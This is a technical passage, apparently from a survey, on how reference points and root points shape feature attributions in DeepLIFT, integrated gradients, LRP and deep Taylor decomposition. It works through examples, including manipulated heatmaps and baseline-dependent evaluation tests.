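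PatternAttribution, an earlier method by Kindermans and other colleagues, takes its root points from the data. For a neuron with weights w, the root point is x − a(w·x), where the vector a describes how the inputs vary together with the neuron's output y. In a linear model,

a = cov[x, y] / (w·cov[x, y])

where cov[x, y] holds the covariance of each input with y. The distance from the root point to x is a(w·x). Dividing the neuron's relevance in proportion to each input's share of w·x then gives input i the fraction wᵢaᵢ, which does not contain x at all.

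Suppose x₁ is a signal plus noise, x₂ is the same noise alone, and the neuron computes x₁ − x₂ to recover the signal. If the signal and noise are independent, x₂ has no covariance with the output, so PatternAttribution gives all the relevance to x₁. Adding 10 to every value of x₂ doesn't change the covariances, so PatternAttribution's result stays the same, but the gradient×input score for x₂ drops by 10.

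The argument is less straightforward for neurons followed by a ReLU. Kindermans and colleagues replace the covariance with E₊[xy] − E₊[x]·E[y], where E₊ averages over the examples with positive y and E over all examples. Taken literally, this expression is not invariant, because adding m to x adds m·(E₊[y] − E[y]), which is zero only if the two averages of y are equal. The published heatmaps for the two networks still match, as they would if both networks used the same set of patterns.

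### A checkered box and a cat

With a black image as the reference, the first shift does not change the heatmap, because the shift is the same at every pixel. To make this reference fail, Kindermans and colleagues chose an m that was a picture of a checkered box. The biases cancel this shift as before, so the network's predictions do not change. But the reference is still a uniform image, while the shifted digits contain the box, so the box is part of the difference between them and appears in the heatmap.

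They then designed a shift to produce a particular explanation. Suppose that someone wants gradient×input to give a chosen digit x the attribution ŝ, here a hand-drawn cat. The shifted image must satisfy

(xᵢ + mᵢ) · ∂S/∂xᵢ = ŝᵢ

at each pixel, and solving for the shift gives

mᵢ = ŝᵢ / (∂S/∂xᵢ) − xᵢ

If a black pixel has a gradient of 0.5 and needs a score of 0.1 to reproduce the cat, the shift mᵢ is 0.2. With a gradient of only 0.01, the same score would need a shift of 10, far outside the normal range of pixel values. Kindermans and colleagues limited the shift to between −0.3 and 0.3 to keep the digit visible, because the explanation would otherwise have shown only the cat.

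The formula was designed for gradient×input on a single image, but the cat also appeared with LRP and with integrated gradients from both references. These methods all use either the shifted pixel values or their distances from a uniform image, and both include the shift m. SmoothGrad does not prevent this, because it averages another method's explanations over noisy copies of the input and so behaves like that method. PatternAttribution was the only method that did not show the cat.

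This manipulation requires control over both the input processing and the first-layer biases. It also depends on the kind of network. In a fully connected first layer, each neuron has its own bias, which can cancel its w·m. In a convolutional layer, each filter uses the same bias across the whole image. If the shift had the shape of a picture, w·m would vary by position, and cancelling it would require a separate bias at each position.

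A cat on top of a digit is easy to notice in a heatmap. Kindermans and colleagues worry more about sound and text, where a misleading explanation has no such obvious shape, and about accidental distortions, which nobody designed to be recognizable.

### DeepLIFT under the same shift

Kindermans and colleagues did not test DeepLIFT, but its behaviour follows from its formula, Rᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · m(xᵢ→S), where m(xᵢ→S) is the multiplier, not the shift.

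Suppose the reference moves with the data, from x′ to x′ + m. Each distance is then

(xᵢ + mᵢ) − (xᵢ′ + mᵢ) = xᵢ − xᵢ′

as before. The cancellation in the first layer works for the reference just as it does for any other input, so every neuron's reference activation is also unchanged. The multipliers depend only on the weights and on these two sets of activations. Both factors stay the same, and therefore so does the attribution. This holds for the RevealCancel rule as well as for Rescale, and for any m, including the checkered box and the cat.

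If the reference stays at zero, DeepLIFT's attributions generally change. An input of zero to the second network produces the same activations as an input of −m to the first. With m = −1 at every pixel, −m is a white image, with every pixel equal to 1. DeepLIFT therefore compares the digit with a black image in the first network and with a white image in the second.

The example neuron gives the following attributions:

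| Encoding | Input | Reference | Reference output | DeepLIFT attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (2, 1) | (0, 0) | 0 | (1.5, 1.5) |
| Lowered by 1, reference moved | (1, 0) | (−1, −1) | 0 | (1.5, 1.5) |
| Lowered by 1, reference left at zero | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | 2 | (1, 0) |

The last attribution is the same as the one that the reference (1, 1) gave in the original encoding, because the shift only changed which reference is called "zero".

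### Is dependence on the reference a failure?

Kindermans and colleagues consider a method unreliable if its explanation changes with something that does not affect the prediction. Users who do not understand the consequences of their choice of reference can unintentionally misrepresent the network.

Sarpong and Commey reply that researchers who use different references are asking different questions. They consider dependence on the reference a failure only if researchers leave the reference unstated or present the result as canonical even though it rests on a choice. Otherwise, they write, "baseline dependence is the correct behaviour."

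Much of the disagreement is about what it means to keep the reference the same. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, list a requirement called affine scale invariance, which says that a feature's attribution should not depend on its zero point or units. For example, temperature should receive the same attribution in Celsius as in Fahrenheit. Under this requirement, the reference is converted along with the input and the model, whereas the fixed-zero tests on MNIST leave the reference unchanged.

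Suppose a model's output rises by 1.8 per degree Celsius, or 1 per degree Fahrenheit, and the temperature is 10 °C (50 °F).

- Gradient×input gives 10 × 1.8 = 18 in Celsius and 50 × 1 = 50 in Fahrenheit, because zero is a different temperature on each scale.
- DeepLIFT and integrated gradients with freezing point as the reference give 18 in Celsius. In Fahrenheit the reference is 32, and they give (50 − 32) × 1 = 18 again.
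- The plain gradient is 1.8 in Celsius and 1 in Fahrenheit. It passed the shift test on MNIST, but it depends on the units.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, prove that integrated gradients always satisfy affine scale invariance. This property applies to each feature separately, so it covers a different shift at every pixel. Integrated gradients would therefore have passed even the checkered-box test if the reference had received the box too. They failed because the rule for choosing the reference was to fill an image with the lowest value in the dataset.

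This defence applies to integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, but not to gradient×input or LRP with a zero root point. The formulas for the latter two have no reference that a user could convert, and a user who doesn't know that they implicitly use zero as the reference can't declare it. By Sarpong and Commey's standard, the dependence of these two methods on the encoding is a failure unless someone states what zero means.

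The black-image reference is a harder test of the reply because a researcher can declare the reference and still get a misleading explanation. Suppose the checkered box adds 0.5 to the pixels in its light squares and nothing elsewhere. The lowest value in the dataset is still 0, so the reference is an image of zeros, which the researcher reports as "black". A black background pixel inside a light square now has the value 0.5, so it differs from the reference by 0.5. In the original encoding, this is equivalent to comparing a pixel of 0 with a reference of −0.5, which is darker than black and never occurs in the data.

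The resulting attribution is complete, and it correctly explains how the digit differs from a strange image with a darker-than-black pattern, but the researcher wanted to know how the digit differs from black. Neither of Sarpong and Commey's conditions for a failure applies, since the researcher stated the reference and need not have called the result canonical. Their reply holds only if stating the reference includes stating what its numbers mean in the encoding. Their reporting checklist allows "zero" as a description of the reference, which would fit both MNIST networks even though their explanations differ.

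It is safer to choose the reference as an unprocessed picture and then process it exactly like the data. A black image would then receive the same checkered box as the digits, and the box would cancel in the difference between input and reference. Using each pixel's lowest value in the data as the reference would also work for a constant shift.

Kindermans and colleagues mention normalizing the data as another remedy. Subtracting the average image, for instance, removes any constant shift but makes the average image the new zero. Using a zero reference then means comparing each digit with the average image, which may not be the comparison the user wants.

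Kindermans and colleagues also caution that such remedies may not work for other transformations, and a simple example shows this for integrated gradients. Sarpong and Commey consider the function x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1) with the reference (0, 0), for which integrated gradients give each feature 1/2. If a program stores the square root of the first feature, u = √x₁, and the model squares it again, the function becomes u²x₂. The input and reference are still (1, 1) and (0, 0), and they represent the same data as before. By Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's formula for products of powers, however, integrated gradients now give 2/3 to the first feature and 1/3 to the second. The attributions change because integrated gradients follow a straight line from the reference to the input, and the straight line in the new encoding is a curve in the old one. Stating which reference was used does not remove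 this dependence on the encoding. DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule avoids this particular problem if the network undoes the square root in a separate first step, because the multiplier for that step converts the change in u back into the change in x₁.

A common test of attributions, called deletion, cannot settle the choice of reference because it depends on one itself. It replaces the highest-scoring pixels one after another and measures how quickly the network's output falls, and the replacement value is a reference. In a linear model, replacing pixel i by a value rᵢ lowers the output by wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ), so the best ranking uses the same reference as the test. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) proves that, for a linear model and a replacement value of zero, gradient×input and integrated gradients are among the methods with the best possible deletion score. With random noise as the replacement, other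 methods are best. If pixels were replaced with zeros in both encodings of a linear digit classifier, gradient×input would get the best possible score each time, even though it explains the same prediction differently in the two encodings.

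## Photographs: black, blurred, average and opposite-class references

A uniformly black image seems a natural reference for photographs because it shows nothing, and it is still a common choice. *OPTIMUS-Prime*, for instance, uses one to compute integrated gradients. However, many objects are partly black, and those parts cannot receive any attribution when the reference is also black.

### The blind spot for the reference colour

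Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT both multiply by a pixel's difference from the reference, xᵢ − xᵢ′, so a black reference gives every black pixel an attribution of zero, even if the network's output depends on that pixel.

Consider a neuron that responds to a dark pixel next to a bright one, with black as 0 and white as 1:

y = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

At the input (0, 1), the neuron returns 1. It needs both pixels, because turning the first one white or the second one black would bring the output down to 0. The attributions depend entirely on the colour of the reference:

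| Reference | Attribution of the black pixel | Attribution of the white pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Black (0, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| White (1, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Mid-grey (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

DeepLIFT and integrated gradients agree in every row. The reference output is 0 each time, and the attributions always sum to 1.

Grey works well here only because neither pixel is grey. A grey reference gives no credit to a grey road or an overcast sky. Using the average image as the reference has the same problem, because the average of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, is a uniform grey, as Sarpong and Commey point out. In colour photographs, the red, green and blue values of each pixel are compared with the reference separately, and any value that matches it gets no credit. A bright yellow bird has high red and green values and almost no blue. A black reference gives no credit to the missing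 blue, although its absence distinguishes yellow from white.

Gradient×input and LRP's epsilon rule always have this blind spot at zero, their implicit reference.

Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, nevertheless defend the black image. They argue that people describe a picture's content relative to black, just as they describe a car's speed relative to the ground, and that pixel values start from zero. They also warn against assuming that the network's output on a black image is zero. DETR, a network that finds and labels objects, returns boxes and class scores even for a completely black picture, so the reference output must be computed by running the network. That advice is sound, but it does not solve the problem of black pixels getting no attribution. In the example above, the output on the black reference is zero, and the black pixel still gets no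 attribution.

### Blurred, noisy and maximum-distance references

Sarpong and Commey credit Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) with cataloguing the common references and their failures. Sturmfels and colleagues studied integrated gradients on image classifiers, and considered several alternatives to a flat colour:

- a blurred copy of the photograph;
- uniform noise, where each pixel takes a random value from the valid range;
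- Gaussian noise, which adds random amounts, centred on zero, to the photograph itself;
- the maximum-distance image, where each pixel takes the valid value farthest from its own.

The differences xᵢ − xᵢ′ show what each reference can highlight. One example is a photograph of a killer whale, which has a black back and white patches, in a grey sea. For simplicity, the blur here replaces each pixel with the average of itself and its two neighbours in the row.

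| Reference | Middle of the black back (0) | Black pixel beside a white patch (0) | White pixel beside the black back (1) | Open sea (0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Blurred | 0 | −0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Maximum distance | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0.5 or −0.5 |
| Uniform noise | −1 to 0 | −1 to 0 | 0 to 1 | −0.5 to 0.5 |
| Gaussian noise | Random, around 0 | Random, around 0 | Random, around 0 | Random, around 0 |

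The blurred reference highlights the border between black and white but gives little or no attribution to the middle of any smooth area, whatever its colour. Attributions therefore concentrate on edges and fine texture. A stronger blur widens the highlighted band around each edge and brings the reference closer to a flat colour.

The maximum-distance reference has no blind spot, because every pixel differs from it by at least half the range. However, it is a high-contrast negative of the photograph, with a white back and black patches, so it still shows the whale's outline. The attributions therefore compare the whale with its negative rather than with a picture without the whale.

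When the reference is a uniform noise image, some pixels are close to their reference values by chance and score near zero, which leaves speckles in the heatmap. Averaging over many noise images removes the speckles. In a linear model, this average equals the attribution from a mid-grey reference, so mid-grey pixels still score zero. In a nonlinear network, they can receive some attribution because the gradients or multipliers vary between noise images.

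When the reference is the photograph with Gaussian noise added, a linear model gives each pixel a score equal to its weight times a random number unrelated to its brightness. One draw therefore gives a noisy version of the plain gradient, and the scores average to zero over many draws. In a real network, any nonzero average comes from the network's nonlinearity.

Integrated gradients also depend on the images between the reference and the photograph. Sarpong and Commey observe that a line from a zero reference first passes through inputs unlike the training data, where training does not constrain the gradients, while a line from a blurred copy can stay closer to the training data. DeepLIFT does not use these intermediate images, so only its reference can be unlike the training data.

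### References on the decision boundary

Another approach is to choose a picture that is neutral to the network rather than one that looks empty to people. In *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025) propose a reference on the decision boundary, where a two-class network gives each class a probability of 0.5. They credit Izzo and colleagues with an earlier version of the idea, limited to single-layer networks. They think the best reference is the boundary point closest to the input that also lies among the data. A line from a distant boundary point may cross the boundary again before reaching the input, in which case integrated gradients mix the slopes of several parts of the boundary.

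Their search algorithm starts from an example and checks which class the network predicts. It then moves the point part of the way towards a randomly chosen example of the other class. The fraction it moves depends on how far the predicted probability is from 0.5. It repeats these steps until the probability is close enough to 0.5. Many runs give a set of boundary points, and the user takes the one nearest to the input.

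Morasso and colleagues tested the search on four synthetic datasets, including 2,500 simulated brain images in which 53 of 5,290 pixels carried information. On the two datasets with only two features, the points it found lay on the boundary computed by an exact method. Integrated gradients gave only positive attributions when the reference was the nearest boundary point, and a mix of positive and negative ones when the reference was farther away. Morasso and colleagues did not test DeepLIFT or LRP or use real photographs, and they report no gain on a deletion test or similar benchmark.

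All-positive attributions are weak evidence that the reference is a good one, because in a linear classifier they follow from the geometry alone. If the logit is z = w·x + b, the nearest boundary point is x − (z/‖w‖²)w, and feature i receives

Rᵢ = z · wᵢ² / ‖w‖²

When the reference for a linear output z is the nearest boundary point, every feature's contribution has the same sign as z. The features also divide z in the same proportions for every input, because those proportions depend only on the weights. Take z = x₁ + 2x₂ − 1 at the input (5, −1), where z = 2. A zero reference gives contributions of (5, −2), so the negative x₂ counts against the class. The nearest boundary point, (4.6, −1.8), gives (0.4, 1.6), so x₂ gets most of the credit. This shows which features take the input across the boundary most directly, but it hides that x₂ is unusually low. Morasso and colleagues recommend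 looking at the distances and the averaged gradients separately to recover the direction of each effect.

For photographs, the nearest boundary point may be a barely altered picture that still shows the object, the kind of reference Sundararajan and colleagues warned against. Requiring the reference to lie among the data is supposed to exclude such pictures, but the experiments did not test this on photographs.

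### References from the opposite class

*Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (Vu, Vo and colleagues, 2025) takes its reference for tissue slides from real examples of another class. A slide is too large for a network to process at once, so a program cuts it into patches and a pretrained network turns each patch into a list of numbers, which the classifier takes as input. An all-zero list does not represent black or anything else in particular, and an average over the dataset is skewed towards the most common class. To explain why a classifier found a tumour, Vu and colleagues therefore draw reference patches from 30 slides without tumours.

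They also change the explained output. Where ordinary integrated gradients divide the change in a class's output, their method divides the squared distance between the logits for the slide and the logits for the reference:

Σᵢ Rᵢ = ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖²

Squaring removes the direction of the change. If the tumour logit rises by 2 and the normal logit falls by 2, the total is 8, and it is also 8 if the tumour logit falls by 2 and the normal logit rises by 2.

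To compare methods, Vu and colleagues start with patches from the opposite class and replace them with patches from the slide, highest attribution first. A method scores higher the earlier the classifier reaches the correct answer. On breast cancer slides from the CAMELYON16 collection, with a widely used classifier called CLAM, the new method scored 0.950 and ordinary integrated gradients 0.891. With a simpler classifier, the scores were 0.965 and 0.962. The difference was larger for one type of lung cancer, where the new method scored 0.603 with CLAM and integrated gradients 0.396.

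These gains come from the new explained output. They do not show that an opposite-class reference is better, because every version of integrated gradients in the comparison used the same reference. Plain gradients, which use no reference, scored 0.893 on the breast cancer slides with CLAM, practically the same as ordinary integrated gradients. The test also starts from opposite-class patches, so it would probably favour an opposite-class reference. Vu and colleagues do not report a direct comparison with zero or average references.

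### Deletion and insertion tests

Each of these references has an argument in its favour, so researchers have tried to choose between them by experiment. One method is the deletion test, which replaces pixels in order, starting with the highest-scoring. The output should fall quickly, so a smaller area under the output curve is better. The insertion test starts with every pixel replaced and restores the pixels in the same order. The output should rise quickly, so a larger area is better.

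*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) uses the usual replacement values, zeros for deletion and a blurred copy for insertion.

*Spectral Integrated Gradients* and its rivals show how much a reference can matter on such a test. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) measures the insertion score minus the deletion score on 500 ImageNet pictures, for ordinary integrated gradients and for two variants that replace the straight line with another path:

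| Method | All-zero reference | Average-colour reference | Blurred reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided integrated gradients | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral integrated gradients | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

Higher scores are better, and each of the three methods has a different best reference. The score for ordinary integrated gradients nearly doubles when a blurred copy of the image replaces zeros as the reference, but the spectral version scores best with zeros. Even if the test were perfect, its result for a reference would apply only to the method tested, and none of the three is DeepLIFT or LRP.

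Results also differ between photographs and tabular data. In *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*, Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021) compared six kinds of reference for DeepLIFT, integrated gradients and two methods based on Shapley values. They used five tabular datasets, on topics including credit card fraud, spam and criminal reoffending. They replaced the highest-scoring features with random noise and measured how much worse the predictions became. No reference was always best, but constant, blurred, Gaussian and training-data references did better than uniform noise and maximum distance, which often did little better than chance. Uniform noise had done well on photographs in the study by Sturmfels and colleagues.

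Haug and colleagues suggest that references work better the more closely they match the distribution of the data. The success of the constant reference fits this explanation. They had shifted every continuous feature to an average of zero, so zero was a typical value in their tables, whereas a black pixel is an extreme one.

### The replacement value can decide the winner

*Back to the Baseline* examines the choice of replacement value. Its main experiment applied more than 15 attribution methods to ResNet50, a standard image classifier, on over 2,000 ImageNet pictures. The replacements included noise, single colours, local averages, shuffled pixels and images that kept only some of the original's spatial frequencies. The methods' ranking on the deletion test changed greatly with the replacement. Rankings were similarly unstable for a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into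 patches and relates them to each other.

The instability occurs even in a linear model, where the best order for deletion depends on the replacement value. Suppose the output is 3x₁ + x₂, which equals 1.5 at the input (0.2, 0.9). Gradient×input gives (0.6, 0.9), which ranks x₂ first, while the plain gradient is (3, 1), which ranks x₁ first. The table shows the output after replacing one pixel and then both.

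| Replacement | Gradient×input order | Plain gradient order | Lower curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the pixel to 0 | 0.6, then 0 | 0.9, then 0 | Gradient×input |
| Darken the pixel by 0.2 | 1.3, then 0.7 | 0.9, then 0.7 | Plain gradient |
| Add noise averaging 0.5 | 2.0, then 3.5 | 3.0, then 3.5 | Gradient×input |

LRP and DeepLIFT with a zero reference agree with gradient×input here, so the first row applies to them too.

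The last row contradicts the proposition in *Back to the Baseline* that plain gradients are optimal when the replacement adds uniform noise between 0 and 1. This noise raises a pixel by 0.5 on average, so changing the pixels with the largest weights raises the output the most. Replacing them first therefore gives the worst deletion score. The proof applies an inequality about reordered sums in the wrong direction. The paper's broader conclusion still holds, because plain gradients give the best score for the replacement in the second row.

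Insertion looked more dependable because its rankings changed much less across 11 replacements and 14,000 explanations for ResNet50. But 80% of the insertion score came from images unlike anything in the training data, as measured by the distance between their internal representations and those of the nearest training image. For deletion, 80% of the score came from images still fairly similar to the training data. The insertion test may therefore favor methods that quickly make the image resemble the training data again, which would explain why the replacement has little effect on the rankings. Subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score did not help, because the combined ranking also changed with the replacement.

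*Back to the Baseline* finds that the more information an existing replacement removes, the less the resulting image resembles those the network was trained on. Filling the deleted area with a realistic generated background does not solve this problem. If a network recognizes huskies by the snow around them, filling the area with more snow adds to the evidence that the deletion should remove.

The proposed remedy is to optimize a replacement image for each network. The optimization brings the activations feeding the network's last layer as close to zero as possible, so that only that layer's biases determine the logits. It keeps the strength of each spatial frequency at the dataset average and changes only the phases, which keeps the image closer to a natural one. The images looked very different for different networks. They removed more information than most existing replacements while staying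 closer to familiar data. However, the optimization may miss the best image, and a better trade-off does not prove that the resulting rankings are correct.

### Reversed rankings and averaged tests

A researcher could exploit this freedom to make a favoured method win. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, demonstrate this with LRP, the size of the plain gradient, and KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by switching groups of features on and off. On the MNIST digits, changing only the replacement reversed LRP's position from last to first. Lower scores are better:

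| Method | Uniform noise | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 25.19 | 19.31 |
| Size of the gradient | 20.23 | 22.96 |
| KernelSHAP | 23.94 | 24.87 |

If black is encoded as zero, LRP's epsilon rule may be part of the reason, because it gives the black background no relevance and ranks only the pixels in the pen strokes. Blurring mainly changes pixels in and around the strokes, whereas noise also brightens the background, which LRP cannot rank.

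Wickstrøm and colleagues then searched 18 combinations of replacement, number of pixels per step and normalization of the scores. On a set of chest X-rays, they could make any of the three methods come first. On ImageNet, the gradient came first whichever method they tried to favour.

They suggest ranking the methods under every reasonable setting and averaging the ranks. *Learn to Rank* (2026) similarly averages its scores over black, average-colour and blurred replacements. Averaging makes it harder to pick a convenient setting, but someone still has to decide which settings are reasonable, and an average over several poor replacements may not be a good test.

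A test on a transformer doesn't need a replacement colour. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) compared seven methods for explaining a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans. Besides replacing patches with fixed intensities, it used attention masking, which prevents the network from using the selected patches at all. The table gives deletion scores (lower is better) for the two best methods and for a random order.

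| Removal | Random order | Grad-CAM | Gradient Attention Rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.346 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.342 |
| Scan's lowest intensity | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.327 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 |

The best-scoring method changes, but the differences are well within the uncertainty. The clearer finding is that with black patches, even the best methods hardly beat a random order. "Black" here meant ten standard deviations below the average intensity, darker than anything in the test scans, so a few such patches may have disrupted the network wherever they were. The methods were much easier to distinguish from chance with attention masking. The study did not include DeepLIFT or LRP, and the classifier was right only 57% of the time.

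### When methods disagree because their references differ

References can also explain why attribution methods disagree about the same prediction. Koenen and Wright (2024) studied this in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, using simulated tabular data where they knew each feature's true effect. One of their examples sums several effects, including those of X₁ (mean 0) and X₂ (mean 2), which both have a weight of 1.

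If a network has learned these effects exactly, a row with X₁ = 1.5 and X₂ = 2.2 has attributions of 1.5 and 2.2 with a zero reference, so X₂ ranks higher. With the average values as the reference, the attributions are 1.5 and 0.2, so X₁ ranks higher. Gradient×input and LRP's epsilon rule always produce the first result because their reference is zero. DeepLIFT and integrated gradients can produce either, depending on the reference.

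In such a model, changing the reference shifts a feature's attribution by the same amount in every row. This can completely change how features rank within a row, but it doesn't affect how each feature's attributions vary across rows. Koenen and Wright therefore measured how well each feature's attributions correlated with its true effects over 1,000 rows, and repeated the simulation 200 times. When they shifted continuous features to an average of zero and gave each category its own column, most methods agreed closely. They conclude that the disagreement is "mainly caused by different baselines."

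The results include exceptions to this conclusion. Plain gradients, which measure sensitivity, often failed to match the true effects however the data were prepared. An LRP rule that weights positive and negative contributions differently also did poorly. Gradient×input and LRP's epsilon rule had trouble with nonlinear effects, while DeepLIFT and integrated gradients with average values as the reference remained accurate. The simulations had no correlated or interacting features, which are common in photographs, so references may account for less of the disagreement there.

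## Relevance propagation: references hidden in the rules

Users of DeepLIFT or integrated gradients supply a reference or accept a default, whereas users of LRP choose a rule for passing relevance from each layer to the one below, without having to specify a reference. The epsilon rule's implicit reference is zero, but most other LRP rules have an implicit reference for a neuron's inputs that depends on the neuron's weights, the inputs themselves, or both.

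In *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) derive each relevance propagation rule from a choice of reference for a single neuron. They call this reference the root point and work out where it lies.

### From a root point to a rule

A root point is an input at which the output is zero. If x̃ is a root point of a function f, a first-order Taylor expansion estimates f(x) from the slopes at x̃:

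f(x) ≈ Σᵢ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x̃) · (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ)

Each term of the sum is the attribution of one input. Montavon and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a building. A good root point is the same photograph with the building blurred, because the two pictures then differ only in the building, and the trees and sky around it receive no attribution.

Finding such a picture for a whole network is difficult. The chapter *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, by Samek, Arras and colleagues, including several of LRP's developers, explains that a network has many reachable root points, but only a few are meaningful. A picture even slightly unlike the training data can make the network behave oddly, and the gradients of a deep network are too noisy for one expansion to capture its behaviour. Deep Taylor decomposition therefore expands one neuron at a time.

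Take a ReLU neuron with weights w and bias b that returns a positive value, h = w·x + b. Starting from its input x, move along some direction v until the output reaches zero:

x̃ = x − t·v, where w·x̃ + b = 0

Solving for the distance gives t = h / (w·v). Between x̃ and x the neuron is linear, with slope wᵢ for input i, so the contribution of input i is

Rᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − x̃ᵢ) = wᵢvᵢ / (Σₖ wₖvₖ) · h

Under the general propagation rule, each input receives the fraction wᵢvᵢ / Σₖ wₖvₖ, and the fractions sum to 1 for any direction that can reach zero. In a deep network, the rule divides a hidden neuron's relevance rather than its output. Montavon and colleagues assume that this relevance is the neuron's output times a roughly constant positive factor. That factor cancels from the numerator and denominator, so the same fractions apply.

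The rules differ only in v:

- **The w² rule** moves straight towards the nearest root point, which means v = w. The fractions become wᵢ² / Σₖ wₖ².
- **The z⁺ rule** lowers only the inputs with positive weights, each in proportion to its value, so vᵢ = xᵢ where wᵢ is positive and 0 elsewhere. The fractions become xᵢwᵢ⁺ / Σₖ xₖwₖ⁺, where wᵢ⁺ is the weight if it is positive and 0 otherwise.
- **The zero rule** lowers all the inputs in proportion, v = x, and the fractions are xᵢwᵢ / Σₖ xₖwₖ. Without a bias, the root point is zero itself. The epsilon rule adds a small stabilizing term.
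- **The gamma rule** lies between the last two. It multiplies vᵢ by 1 + γ where the weight is positive. With γ = 0 it is the zero rule, and as γ grows it approaches z⁺.

The w² fractions match those for a linear classifier when the reference is the nearest boundary point. PatternAttribution also fits the formula, with a direction v estimated from the data.

For pixels, Montavon and colleagues add a rule, zᴮ, that respects the permitted range of values. For each first-layer neuron, the root point lies on the line from the picture towards the image to which that neuron responds least, which is black wherever the neuron's weight is positive and white wherever it is negative.

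The choice affects whether a first-layer rule's fractions stay the same when the pixel encoding changes. If an encoding shift changes only the inputs and first-layer biases, the w² fractions stay the same because they depend only on the weights. The zᴮ fractions also stay the same if the user shifts the black and white values too. The zero and z⁺ fractions change because they contain the pixel values.

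However, heatmaps can fit the object less closely when the rule ignores the pixel values. Montavon and colleagues trained a network with 400 hidden neurons to detect a digit from 0 to 3 beside a distracting digit from 4 to 9. The w² rule gave blurred heatmaps that were not quite aligned with the digit. The zᴮ heatmaps were also blurred, but they covered the digit and lined up with it.

### One score divided in four ways

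A small network shows how much the rule can matter:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂)

y = h₁ + h₂

At the input (2, 1), both hidden neurons output 3, so y = 6 and each neuron has a relevance of 3 to pass down.

Under the z⁺ rule, h₁ passes 2 to x₁ and 1 to x₂. For h₂, x₂ has a negative weight, so x₁ receives all 3, and the totals are 5 for x₁ and 1 for x₂. Under the w² rule, h₁ passes 1.5 to each input because its weights are equal. The squared weights of h₂ are 4 and 1, so x₁ receives 2.4 and x₂ receives 0.6, and the totals are 3.9 and 2.1.

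| Rule | Root point for h₁ | Root point for h₂ | Attribution (x₁, x₂) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (6, 0) |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | (0, 0) | (0.29, 0.57) | (5.43, 0.57) |
| z⁺ | (0, 0) | (0.5, 1) | (5, 1) |
| w² | (0.5, −0.5) | (0.8, 1.6) | (3.9, 2.1) |

All four attributions sum to 6. Near this input, a slight increase in x₂ raises h₁ and lowers h₂ by the same amount, so the output does not change. The zero rule therefore assigns x₂ zero relevance. The z⁺ rule counts the positive contribution of x₂ to h₁ and ignores its negative contribution to h₂. The w² rule also credits x₂ for its effect on h₂, because the root point for h₂ has x₂ at 1.6, and lowering x₂ from 1.6 to its actual value of 1 raises h₂.

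The table also shows why users of relevance propagation cannot state their reference the way DeepLIFT users can. The z⁺ rule compares h₁ with its value at (0, 0) and h₂ with its value at (0.5, 1). A large network has a separate root point for each active neuron, and there may be no single input that corresponds to all of them.

Sarpong and Commey point out that some LRP rules can give relevance to a feature that has no effect on the output. The z⁺ rule does so for

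y = ReLU(x₁ + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(x₂))

where the two copies of x₂ always cancel. At (1, 1) the output is 1. The positive contributions are 1 from x₁ and 1 from the first copy of x₂, so z⁺ gives each input 0.5, although x₂ never matters.

### What the theory permits

Sixt and Landgraf (2022) conclude in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* that the theory gives no reason to prefer one of these rules over the others.

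With the general formula, setting vᵢ = pᵢ/wᵢ gives each input i any chosen fraction pᵢ of the relevance, provided that no weight is zero. Montavon and colleagues narrow the choice by requiring root points that the layer could receive, such as non-negative values after a ReLU. This restriction still allows different attributions. For the neuron ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 1) at (2, 1), whose output is 3, the non-negative root points (0, 0.5) and (1, 0) give the attributions (2, 1) and (1, 2), respectively.

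Sixt and Landgraf then examine what happens when the expansion is repeated at each layer. A ReLU network is made up of many linear regions, and within each one the same neurons are active and the gradient is constant. A Taylor expansion without higher-order terms is exact only if the root point lies in the same region as the input. Sixt and Landgraf prove that working layer by layer does not enlarge the region from which a valid root point can come.

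If the root points stay fixed while the input changes slightly, the whole procedure reduces to

R(x) = R(x̃) + ∇f(x) ⊙ (x − x̃)

where ⊙ multiplies the two vectors feature by feature. With a root point of zero and no relevance there, this is gradient×input. The elaborate derivation therefore ends at the gradient, whose noisiness was one of the reasons for developing it.

If the root points move with the input, a suitable choice of root points could justify any explanation. Consider a single activation a with weight w and root value ã, so that its relevance is w(a − ã). The next expansion, one layer down, uses the slope of this relevance with respect to a. If ã is fixed, the slope is w. If ã moves by s for each unit of change in a, the slope is w(1 − s), which is zero when s = 1 and −w when s = 2. The theory includes recommended directions for finding root points but no limit on s.

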